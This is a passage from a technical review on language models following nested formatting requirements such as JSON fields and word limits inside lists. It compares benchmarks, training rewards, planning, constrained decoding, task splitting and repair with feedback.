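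In another experiment, the researchers added 1 to 16 required keywords to maths problems. Eight models met over 94% of the keyword requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords. Changing the order of the prompt or telling the model to prioritize the correct solution made no consistent difference. Six models averaged 89.4% with the standard prompt and 89.9% when told to prioritize the solution.

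To measure attention to the requirements, Qi and colleagues found, at each step, the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention weight. They then calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{requirement tokens' share of that set}}{\text{requirement tokens' share of the whole context}}$$

A score of 2 means that requirement tokens appear among the most-attended tokens twice as often as expected from their number. On maths problems, failed answers usually had higher scores than successful ones, and the gap widened toward the end of the response. Attention to the requirements may disrupt the reasoning, or the model may attend more to the requirements after its reasoning has gone wrong. The comparison doesn't show which comes first.

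Fu and colleagues found a similar effect when they added requirements, which lowered the accuracy of 21 of their 23 models by up to 23 points. They also suggest that models get the answer right at the expense of the requirements, or the reverse, because responses rarely got both right. This is weak evidence of a trade-off. Qwen3 0.6B solved 32% of the problems and met all the requirements on 28%, so it would do both only 9% of the time even if the two were unrelated.

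Mittal reports the largest loss, with o4-mini's maths accuracy falling from 93% to 27%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The 93% is an average over single trivia, exam and maths questions without a formatting requirement, while the 27% is for three maths problems with one. On a single maths problem with a requirement, o4-mini scored 85.9%. On five problems it scored 53.7%, about twice its score on three, and it is hard to see why a real conflict between task and format would ease as the number of problems grew. Mittal's scoring rule for maths takes the last number in the response as the answer, which could easily mis-score a response with several answers.

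Even with these corrections, the main task and its requirements seem to interfere with each other. Models tend to follow requirements less often when the task is harder, and adding requirements can make them fail tasks they would otherwise complete. A limited capacity shared by the task and its requirements would explain both effects, while a fixed priority for the main task explains only the first.

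### Requirements ranked by importance

If models drop what matters least, they should miss minor requirements more often than major ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, provide a test that distinguishes the two. Its 1,000 instructions in Chinese contain an average of 4.24 requirements, of which annotators marked 1.84 as primary and the rest as secondary. A response fails if it misses any primary requirement. Otherwise, its score is

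$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.5A$$

where *A* is the share of secondary requirements it meets. A response passes if its score is above 0.8, a threshold based on how many misses users tolerated. It therefore has to meet more than 60% of the secondary requirements.

Suppose the news site treats the JSON keys and the 60-character headline as primary, and the other three requirements of the brief as secondary. If the only fault is one bullet with 16 words, *A* is 2/3 and the score is 0.83, so the brief passes, but it fails if the only fault is a 75-character headline. Importance and depth are separate properties, because a requirement inside the JSON object can matter more than one that applies to the whole response.

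On the harder half of the benchmark, DeepSeek R1 met every requirement on 52.4% of instructions. It passed the priority test, which requires meeting all the primary requirements and missing fewer than 40% of the secondary ones, on 67.2%. On the 14.8% of instructions that account for the difference, it missed only secondary requirements. These scores reflect what users will accept, but telling whether the model favours primary requirements would require separate per-requirement success rates for primary and secondary requirements.

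Vasileva found that models have stable preferences when two requirements contradict each other. When a prompt requires a particular word and also bans one of its letters, all 15 models tend to keep the word and break the ban. With two to six other requirements in the prompt, they still kept the word 82% to 89% of the time. When two requirements conflicted, models tended to keep the one that takes more planning, even though such requirements are the first to fail on long lists, so a low success rate doesn't imply a low priority. However, these requirements all applied to the same text, and nested requirements normally don't contradict one another.

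### Evidence from business chatbots

In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested 13 models on 600 customer queries from a chatbot company's internal benchmark. Each model had to answer from supplied documents and follow the rules of one of five support agents, such as writing at most four sentences or ending with a question. The models answered 76% to 88% of the queries correctly, but each broke rules between 660 and 1,330 times. GPT-5, the most compliant, broke an average of 1.1 rules per response.

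Each response has one answer to get right and many rules to follow, so these figures don't show that the models answered the question and neglected the rules. The sample agents have roughly ten rules each. If all ten applied, 1.1 violations per response would mean 89% compliance, almost the same as GPT-5's 88% accuracy. Models that broke fewer rules also tended to answer more accurately (the correlation between violations and accuracy is −0.72), so there is no sign that the compliant models neglected the task to follow the rules. The violation counts are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, judged all the responses.

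The prompts are nested, although Tripathi and colleagues don't analyse them that way. A model had to return a JSON object with the fields "answer" and "knowledge_ids", and the agent's rules applied to the text in "answer". Two of the agents also required HTML inside that field. The researchers mention GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as models that failed to produce it, and suspect that diluted attention was the cause. However, the sample answer in the prompt has no HTML, so a model that copied it would break the HTML rule however it prioritised the instructions. The researchers say they couldn't isolate a single mechanism behind the violations.

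### Leaves, containers and depth

IFHierBench provides the main evidence on whether leaves fail more often than containers. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and especially Gemini 3 Flash, many failures seem to begin with a missing or unreadable container, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The four weaker models fit the hypothesis better, since they often missed individual leaves even when the surrounding structure was present. But most of the leaves they missed involved counting, which is difficult regardless of how much priority it gets.

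A broader version of the hypothesis could explain missing containers. A model may treat every format requirement, even the outermost one, as subordinate to the main task, and write a good news brief in ordinary prose. Mao and Chen can't confirm or rule this out because their checkers never test whether the response does the main task.

Of the four predictions, researchers have tested only the one about leaves and containers at different depths, and only indirectly. The studies of task difficulty, prominence and damage to the task mostly used requirements that apply to the whole response. Mao and Chen varied depth but not task difficulty or the prominence of a requirement, and Tripathi and colleagues varied none of the three.

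A direct test could keep the news brief's requirement tree fixed and change the source material from one short article to three conflicting ones. Half of the prompts would repeat the 15-word limit at the end. Judges would score the brief's quality, and code would check each leaf and container. The results would support the headline-task hypothesis if the harder material led to more overlong bullets but did not affect the JSON object or the brief's quality, and if repeating the limit brought the bullets back within it.

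## What training, planning and repair change

A model that keeps to a 15-word limit in a whole answer but breaks it inside a list may have had too little training with lists. Mao and Chen found that every model they tested lost the most accuracy at the first level of nesting, and they similarly suggest that this is because training prompts mostly contain flat requirements. They inferred this explanation from the scores and didn't inspect any training data.

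They make a similar argument about length in characters, the hardest type of requirement in their test. IFEval has a checker for word counts but none for an exact number of characters, so models have probably had less practice with characters. (Models also read and write tokens, not letters, which makes characters hard to count however much practice they get.)

The few published training recipes are consistent with this explanation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, used a large model to expand simple instructions into ones with two to six requirements each, such as length limits, structural templates and keywords. It counts these requirements but doesn't group them by the part of the answer they apply to. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses 3,000 prompts and rewards the model for the share of requirements it meets, which treats them as a flat list. But neither recipe shows what GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus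 4.6 was trained on.

### Training on requirements with a scope

If lack of practice is the problem, training on scoped requirements should help more than training on flat ones. The most relevant test is in *ScopeIF*, for which Wen and colleagues wrote 16,968 training instructions with requirements on particular parts of the answer, such as paragraphs or sentences. They used these to train two small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker gives each one a reward, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those with higher rewards. The table shows the results on IFHierBench, with those for three earlier training sets that mostly ignore scope (HIR, VerIF and MulDimIF).

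| Training data and reward | 4B, all-pass | 4B, per-requirement | 8B, all-pass | 8B, per-requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| MulDimIF | 14.7% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| HIR | 16.0% | 25.4% | 17.3% | 30.7% |
| VerIF | 16.5% | 30.9% | 16.7% | 27.9% |
| Scoped data, all-or-nothing reward | 17.3% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 31.3% |
| Scoped data, averaged reward | 18.8% | 32.6% | 20.5% | 35.6% |
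| Scoped data, graded reward | 18.8% | 39.4% | 21.7% | 36.6% |

Scoped data helped more than the earlier sets, even with a plain averaged reward. But the gain in all-pass rates doesn't prove that the models learned to handle nesting, because a model could reach even the highest score, 21.7%, by getting only flat prompts right.

The per-requirement rates are more informative. They rose by 14 and 11 points with the graded reward. Flat prompts contain only about 7% of the benchmark's requirements, by the estimate in the section on the number of requirements, so improvement on those prompts can add at most about 7 points. The models must therefore have met more requirements in nested prompts too, though perhaps not enough to complete many of those prompts.

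The graded reward gives partial credit for near misses, which matters because the model can't learn from a group of responses that all score zero. The credit for a failed requirement is

$$r = e^{-3v}$$

where *v* is the size of the violation relative to a suitable scale. If the scale for the headline is its limit of 60 characters, a 75-character headline has *v* = 15/60 and earns 0.47, while a 61-character headline earns 0.95. To stop partial credit from adding up to more than a requirement fully met, Wen and colleagues average it over the failed requirements and count the result as at most one extra requirement. A news brief whose only fault is the 75-character headline then scores (4 + 0.47)/5, or 0.89. The all-or-nothing reward would be 0.

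Training on flat requirements also helps models follow scoped ones to some extent. On the drafting tasks in *LIFT*, Qwen3 32B scored 0.691 on documents with an outline before any extra training. Training on tasks without outlines raised this to 0.798, and training on a mixture of both kinds raised it to 0.919. Flat training alone therefore produced almost half of the mixture's gain. These scores may overstate what the model learned, because the same scoring function, including its lenient judge, produced both the training rewards and the test scores.

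Gains from such training may not extend to other kinds of nesting. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, gained 39.9 points on the drafting tasks but only 0.3 on ComplexBench, which includes nested conditions. This supports the view that training matters, but the training prompts may have to resemble those the model is given later.

The choice of reward can also make responses worse. Training the same model on IFTrain, a set that rewards responses for passing code checks, shortened the median response on held-out prompts from 114 words to 28.5 and later to 18. Some responses contained little more than the required words. Training on the drafting tasks, where a judge also checks the content of each section, did not have this effect.

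### When averaging gives the wrong reward

Rewards usually average over the requirements in a prompt, which makes sense if the requirements are independent. But if a prompt sets three steps that build on one another, a response that fails only the first step earns the same average, 2/3, as one that fails only the last. The reward doesn't favor the second response, even though the first went wrong at the start. When a prompt contains conditions, averaging can even reward a model for following the wrong branch. For example, a shop's polite refusal would earn credit for being under 60 words even if the customer should have received a refund.

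Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, changed both the training prompts and the reward to take account of such links. They had GPT-4.1 add one to five requirements to existing instructions and arrange them in a tree. Each leaf earns 1 if the response meets the requirement and 0 if not. Code checks matters such as length and keywords, and a small trained model judges matters such as tone. The reward then passes up the tree according to the type of each node:

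- A *parallel* node, whose requirements all apply together, takes the average of its children.
- A *sequential* node also takes an average, but each earlier step that the response fails halves the credit for every later step.
- A *conditional* node takes the reward of the branch that applies and ignores the other.
- A *nested* node combines smaller structures, and the calculation applies the right rule to each of them in turn.

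For a sequence of *m* steps, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda^{f_j}\, a_j$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the reward for step *j*, *f<sub>j</sub>* is the number of earlier steps that the response didn't fully meet, and *λ* is 0.5.

Ren and colleagues work through one response to an instruction about a news article. The response should first output exactly "READY", then give a summary in bullet points, then translate it into Chinese. The article is about finance, so two further requirements apply, and a separate rule concerns commas. The response misses "READY" and breaks the comma rule but meets the other four requirements. A plain average over these six gives

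$$\frac{0+1+1+1+1+0}{6} = 0.67$$

Under the new rules, the sequence earns (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, the finance branch earns (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the comma rule earns 0. The final reward is

$$\frac{0.33+1+0}{3} = 0.44$$

Half of the difference comes from the penalty for missing "READY". Without that penalty, the sequence would score 0.67 and the total would be 0.56. The rest comes from grouping. The comma rule is one of three groups, so it counts for a third of the total, compared with a sixth in the plain average. Each step in the sequence counts for at most a ninth. A requirement deep in the tree therefore tends to affect the reward less than one near the top, whether or not it matters less to the user.

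LSRIF uses a tree, but it trains models on nested logic rather than nested output. One of its requirement types is that the whole answer be JSON, but none applies to a single field. A researcher could adapt the sequential rule to the news brief by treating the JSON object as the first step and the rules for its fields as later steps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that would also suit containers. A response that clearly fails any essential criterion receives zero reward, however well it meets minor criteria. The risk is that a model that rarely produces the container correctly will receive zero reward nearly every time and get no guidance on how to improve.

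### What the structured reward achieved

Ren and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the models' scores on ComplexBench. "Imitation" means the model learned by copying a stronger model's answers to the training prompts.

| Model | Before | Imitation | LSRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.9 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Distill-Qwen 7B | 55.2 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
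| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.6 | 61.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Distill-Qwen 14B | 72.7 | 70.5 | 75.5 |

All six models improved, but the best two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, gained less than a point. Ren and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test models above 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would help the models that lead IFHierBench.

To find out which part of the method mattered, they retrained Distill-Qwen 7B with parts of it removed.

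| Training of Distill-Qwen 7B | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Flat prompts, averaged reward | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| Structured prompts, averaged reward | 67.6 | 42.0 |
| Structured prompts, structured reward | 71.5 | 47.0 |

Flat prompts with an averaged reward produced at least three quarters of the gain on both tests. Structured prompts did worse than flat ones when the reward was averaged, which supports the claim that averaging misleads the model when requirements depend on one another. With the structured reward, structured prompts did better than flat ones, but only by about 2 points.

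These tests are poorly suited to the question because IFEval's requirements aren't nested. Yet removing only the penalty for failed earlier steps lowered the IFEval score by 2.8 points, and in a similar run with Qwen2.5 7B it eliminated 4.7 of the 5.8 points gained. It is unclear why learning to respect the order of steps would help with prompts that have no steps. The penalty may have a more general benefit, or scores may vary by a few points between training runs.

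The direct evidence on nesting comes from the ComplexBench instructions that combine conditions with sequences.

| Model | Depth 2, before | Depth 2, after | Depth 3, before | Depth 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.7 | 44.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| Distill-Qwen 14B | 64.1 | 68.7 | 54.7 | 69.1 |

Both models gained more at depth 3, and the larger one no longer did worse there than at depth 2. We would expect this if the models had lacked practice with nested logic. But ComplexBench has only a few dozen instructions this deep, so the 14-point gain is uncertain. There are also no comparable figures for a model trained on flat prompts.

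Ren and colleagues also report that training increased attention to words such as "first", "then" and "else", and to words that state requirements, such as "lowercase". They measured this by multiplying each word's internal representation by the gradient, which shows how sensitive the response's probability is to that word, rather than by using the attention weight described earlier. They show the change on a few example prompts and give no average over a test set. They also found that the parts of the network that compute attention scores often changed more in the middle and upper layers. These results are compatible with better use of attention having improved compliance, but they don't show that it did.

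### Reasoning and planning

A developer using a finished model can't retrain it but can ask it to plan. Mao and Chen believe that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept some of their accuracy at depth 3 because the models reasoned about the requirement tree before answering. To study this, Mao and Chen recorded where each requirement first came up in the models' reasoning on the 150 depth-3 prompts.

The two main orders in which a model can go through a tree are depth-first and breadth-first. Suppose the news brief's prompt had put the list of three bullets before the headline. In depth-first order, the model would handle the list, then the 15-word limit inside it, and then the headline. In breadth-first order, it would handle the list and the headline before the 15-word limit. Claude's reasoning was closer to depth-first order on 67% of the prompts and GPT-5.5's on 62%. The rest were closer to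 breadth-first.

The models may have been following the order of the prompt rather than planning. IFHierBench's program builds each tree depth-first and prints the requirements in that order in the news brief prompt. Claude usually began with a numbered list that only repeated the prompt, so Mao and Chen removed it. But if the reasoning after the list covered the requirements in their printed order, it would still count as depth-first. Mao and Chen also don't report whether responses with depth-first reasoning were more often correct.

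Neither model was run at low effort, so the benefit of reasoning on nested prompts is unknown. Measuring it would only require running the same prompts at that setting. Reasoning could help or hurt, since it has sometimes lowered compliance in other tests.

Vasileva did test planning directly, on flat prompts. She told three models to plan before writing and compared them with runs that had the same output limit but no planning instruction. With *k* requirements, the per-requirement rates followed these curves:

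$$\text{without a plan: } 93.0\% \times 0.948^{k-1} \qquad \text{with a plan: } 90.2\% \times 0.952^{k-1}$$

At eight requirements, both give 64%. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 always followed the planning instruction, so the lack of benefit isn't because they ignored it. (DeepSeek V4 Pro followed it 56% of the time.)

Planning could still help with nested prompts. A flat list has no structure to work out in advance, and a plan does little to help a model count words as it writes. With a nested prompt, the model could first outline the empty containers and then fill them in, but nobody seems to have tested this.

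### Enforcing the container

For JSON, software can guarantee the outline. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Constrained decoding* sets the probability to zero for any token that would break a given format, and the model chooses from the rest. Many services offer this as "structured outputs". The developer supplies a schema, which formally describes the keys and the type of value each one holds, and the software converts it into rules for which tokens may come next. With a schema for the news brief, the model can't name the list "points", put a comma after the last bullet or wrap the object in backticks.

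Enforcing the containers is the right remedy for the failures that seem to lower GPT-5.5's accuracy the most. By the earlier estimate, about 51% of its depth-3 responses with a usable structure meet every requirement. Enforcement might therefore raise its all-pass rate at depth 3 from 35% to about 51%, if it has no side effects and works for all of the containers.

In practice, enforcement isn't perfect. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared results with and without enforcement for three models on 115 audio-based tasks.

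| Model | JSON check, prompt only | JSON check, enforced | Values correct, prompt only | Values correct, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

With enforcement, both Gemini models passed the JSON check about 10 percentage points more often, but GPT-5.4 passed it on about seven fewer responses. None of the models passed it every time. Without enforcement, Gemini 3 Flash failed the check on more than a fifth of the tasks, which fits the earlier inference that many of its failures on IFHierBench began with the outer structure.

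The accuracy of the values hardly changed, because requiring a headline doesn't ensure that it is correct. Small models may have more trouble. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that keeping to a schema can take up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, with the worrying result of a wrong answer in a valid schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also finds that enforcing a schema removes structural failures but leaves errors of meaning. One precaution is to put a free-text reasoning field before the answer field, so that the model can work out the answer before giving it.

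Large nested schemas are harder to enforce. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested models on extracting data from long documents and found that each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard and rejects some schemas. With a 369-field schema for company filings, no model produced valid output, with or without enforcement. The rules the software must build grow with the number of fields, the depth of nesting and the length of lists. Also, when the schema is only in the prompt, a model can skip a section it has trouble with, whereas enforcement makes it write every required field. The news brief has only two fields, so these limits are unlikely to affect it.

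A schema can also include some leaves. *Constrained Decoding* (2026), for example, restricts a numerical answer to between 0 and 9,999,999,999. In the news brief, a schema could fix the list at three items and limit the headline to 60 characters, if the provider supports such rules. But a hard limit only cuts the text off, so the headline may end mid-word if the model hasn't planned for it.

In Mao and Chen's survey, 14.0% of the 1,232 templates asked for JSON, 15.0% for labelled sections, 12.7% for lists and 8.9% for Markdown, and some asked for more than one. Developers who want Markdown could still request JSON and use ordinary code to add the headings afterwards.

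### Splitting the task by scope

Another way to guarantee the containers is to have code build them. For the news brief, the program would request a headline of at most 60 characters containing "report" and "policy", request a single bullet of at most 15 words separately, and then put the pieces together. Each request is flat, so a requirement that was at depth 2 is now at depth 0, and the model can't apply it to the wrong part of the answer.

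There is little recent evidence on how much the older method of splitting nested prompts still helps. Vasileva leaves the question open, and no one seems to have published a test comparing split and unsplit versions of the same prompts.

The drafting tasks in *LIFT* give an indirect estimate of how much splitting a task would help. *LIFT* kept the number of requirements on a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. If the added requirements barely lower the section's score, splitting the task to remove them would help little. Each time the number of requirements elsewhere increased, a section's score changed as follows.

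| Model | Change in section score per step |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5% |

Splitting should therefore help small models more than large ones, at least in documents with clear headings. Large models would benefit mainly because code produces the containers instead of the model. Enforced formats provide the same benefit without extra requests.

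Splitting also has drawbacks. A model that writes each bullet separately may repeat a fact or write bullets that don't match the headline. No single request covers a requirement on the whole response, such as a total of 80 words. The program could include the finished parts in each new request, but the prompts would then get longer again.

Splitting suits conditions better. The shop could first ask the model whether the customer wants a refund, when they bought the item and whether it arrived damaged. Code would compare the dates and choose the branch, and a second request would contain only the instructions for that branch. The model then can't mix up the branches or favour the first one. But splitting doesn't help if the model misreads the email, as *SemTree*'s wrong decisions about bank queries show.

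### Retrying and repairing

Missed leaves remain even when the structure is right. Since code can check many of them, the simplest remedy is to try again until a response passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. Vasileva tested five attempts with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. The all-pass rate rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. The five texts were nearly always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the number of requirements at which the all-pass rate falls below half rose from three to five.

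She also had three models check and revise their own responses, without telling them what was wrong. The all-pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Overall, retries and self-correction each let models handle one or two more requirements. A model that miscounts words while writing may well make the same mistake when checking.

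A program avoids this problem and can report which requirement the model missed. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* tests such feedback on programming tasks. After each failed attempt, the model received its previous code, the original instruction and the requirement it had violated.

| Round of repair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 62.1% |
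| 1 | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 78.6% |

After four rounds, Claude had repaired 55% of its failures and GPT-4o 44%. The starting scores match the models' averages on tasks with a single requirement, so this appears to be a test of repairing one requirement at a time, with no nesting. Retries without feedback would also have fixed some failures, but the test didn't include them for comparison. Part of the gain may not be real, because a judge that sometimes accepts wrong code has more chances to do so over five attempts.

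Feedback on nested output has to identify the right fault. If a stray comma in the JSON makes a checker with gating fail the whole news brief, the feedback should report the comma, because a model that took the five reported failures literally would rewrite a good brief. A strict parser also stops at the first error, so it can hide further faults, as it did in Verma's pipeline. The program should therefore fix what it can, such as backticks, and report the remaining faults together with their locations, for example "bullets, item 2: 17 words, limit 15". It could then ask for a new version of only that bullet, so that the model can't break the headline while repairing the list.

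Enforcing formats and giving feedback on leaves should work well together. With its containers enforced, GPT-5.5 would meet each requirement in a depth-3 prompt about 96.3% of the time, by the same rough calculation as before. If feedback then repaired half of the misses, that rate would rise to about 98.2%, and the chance of meeting all 18 requirements would rise from 51% to 72%. The 72% is twice the published rate, but the estimate uses a repair rate from older models and simpler tasks. IFHierBench's released checkers find the part of a response that each requirement applies to, so researchers could test this estimate by returning the checkers' error messages to the model.
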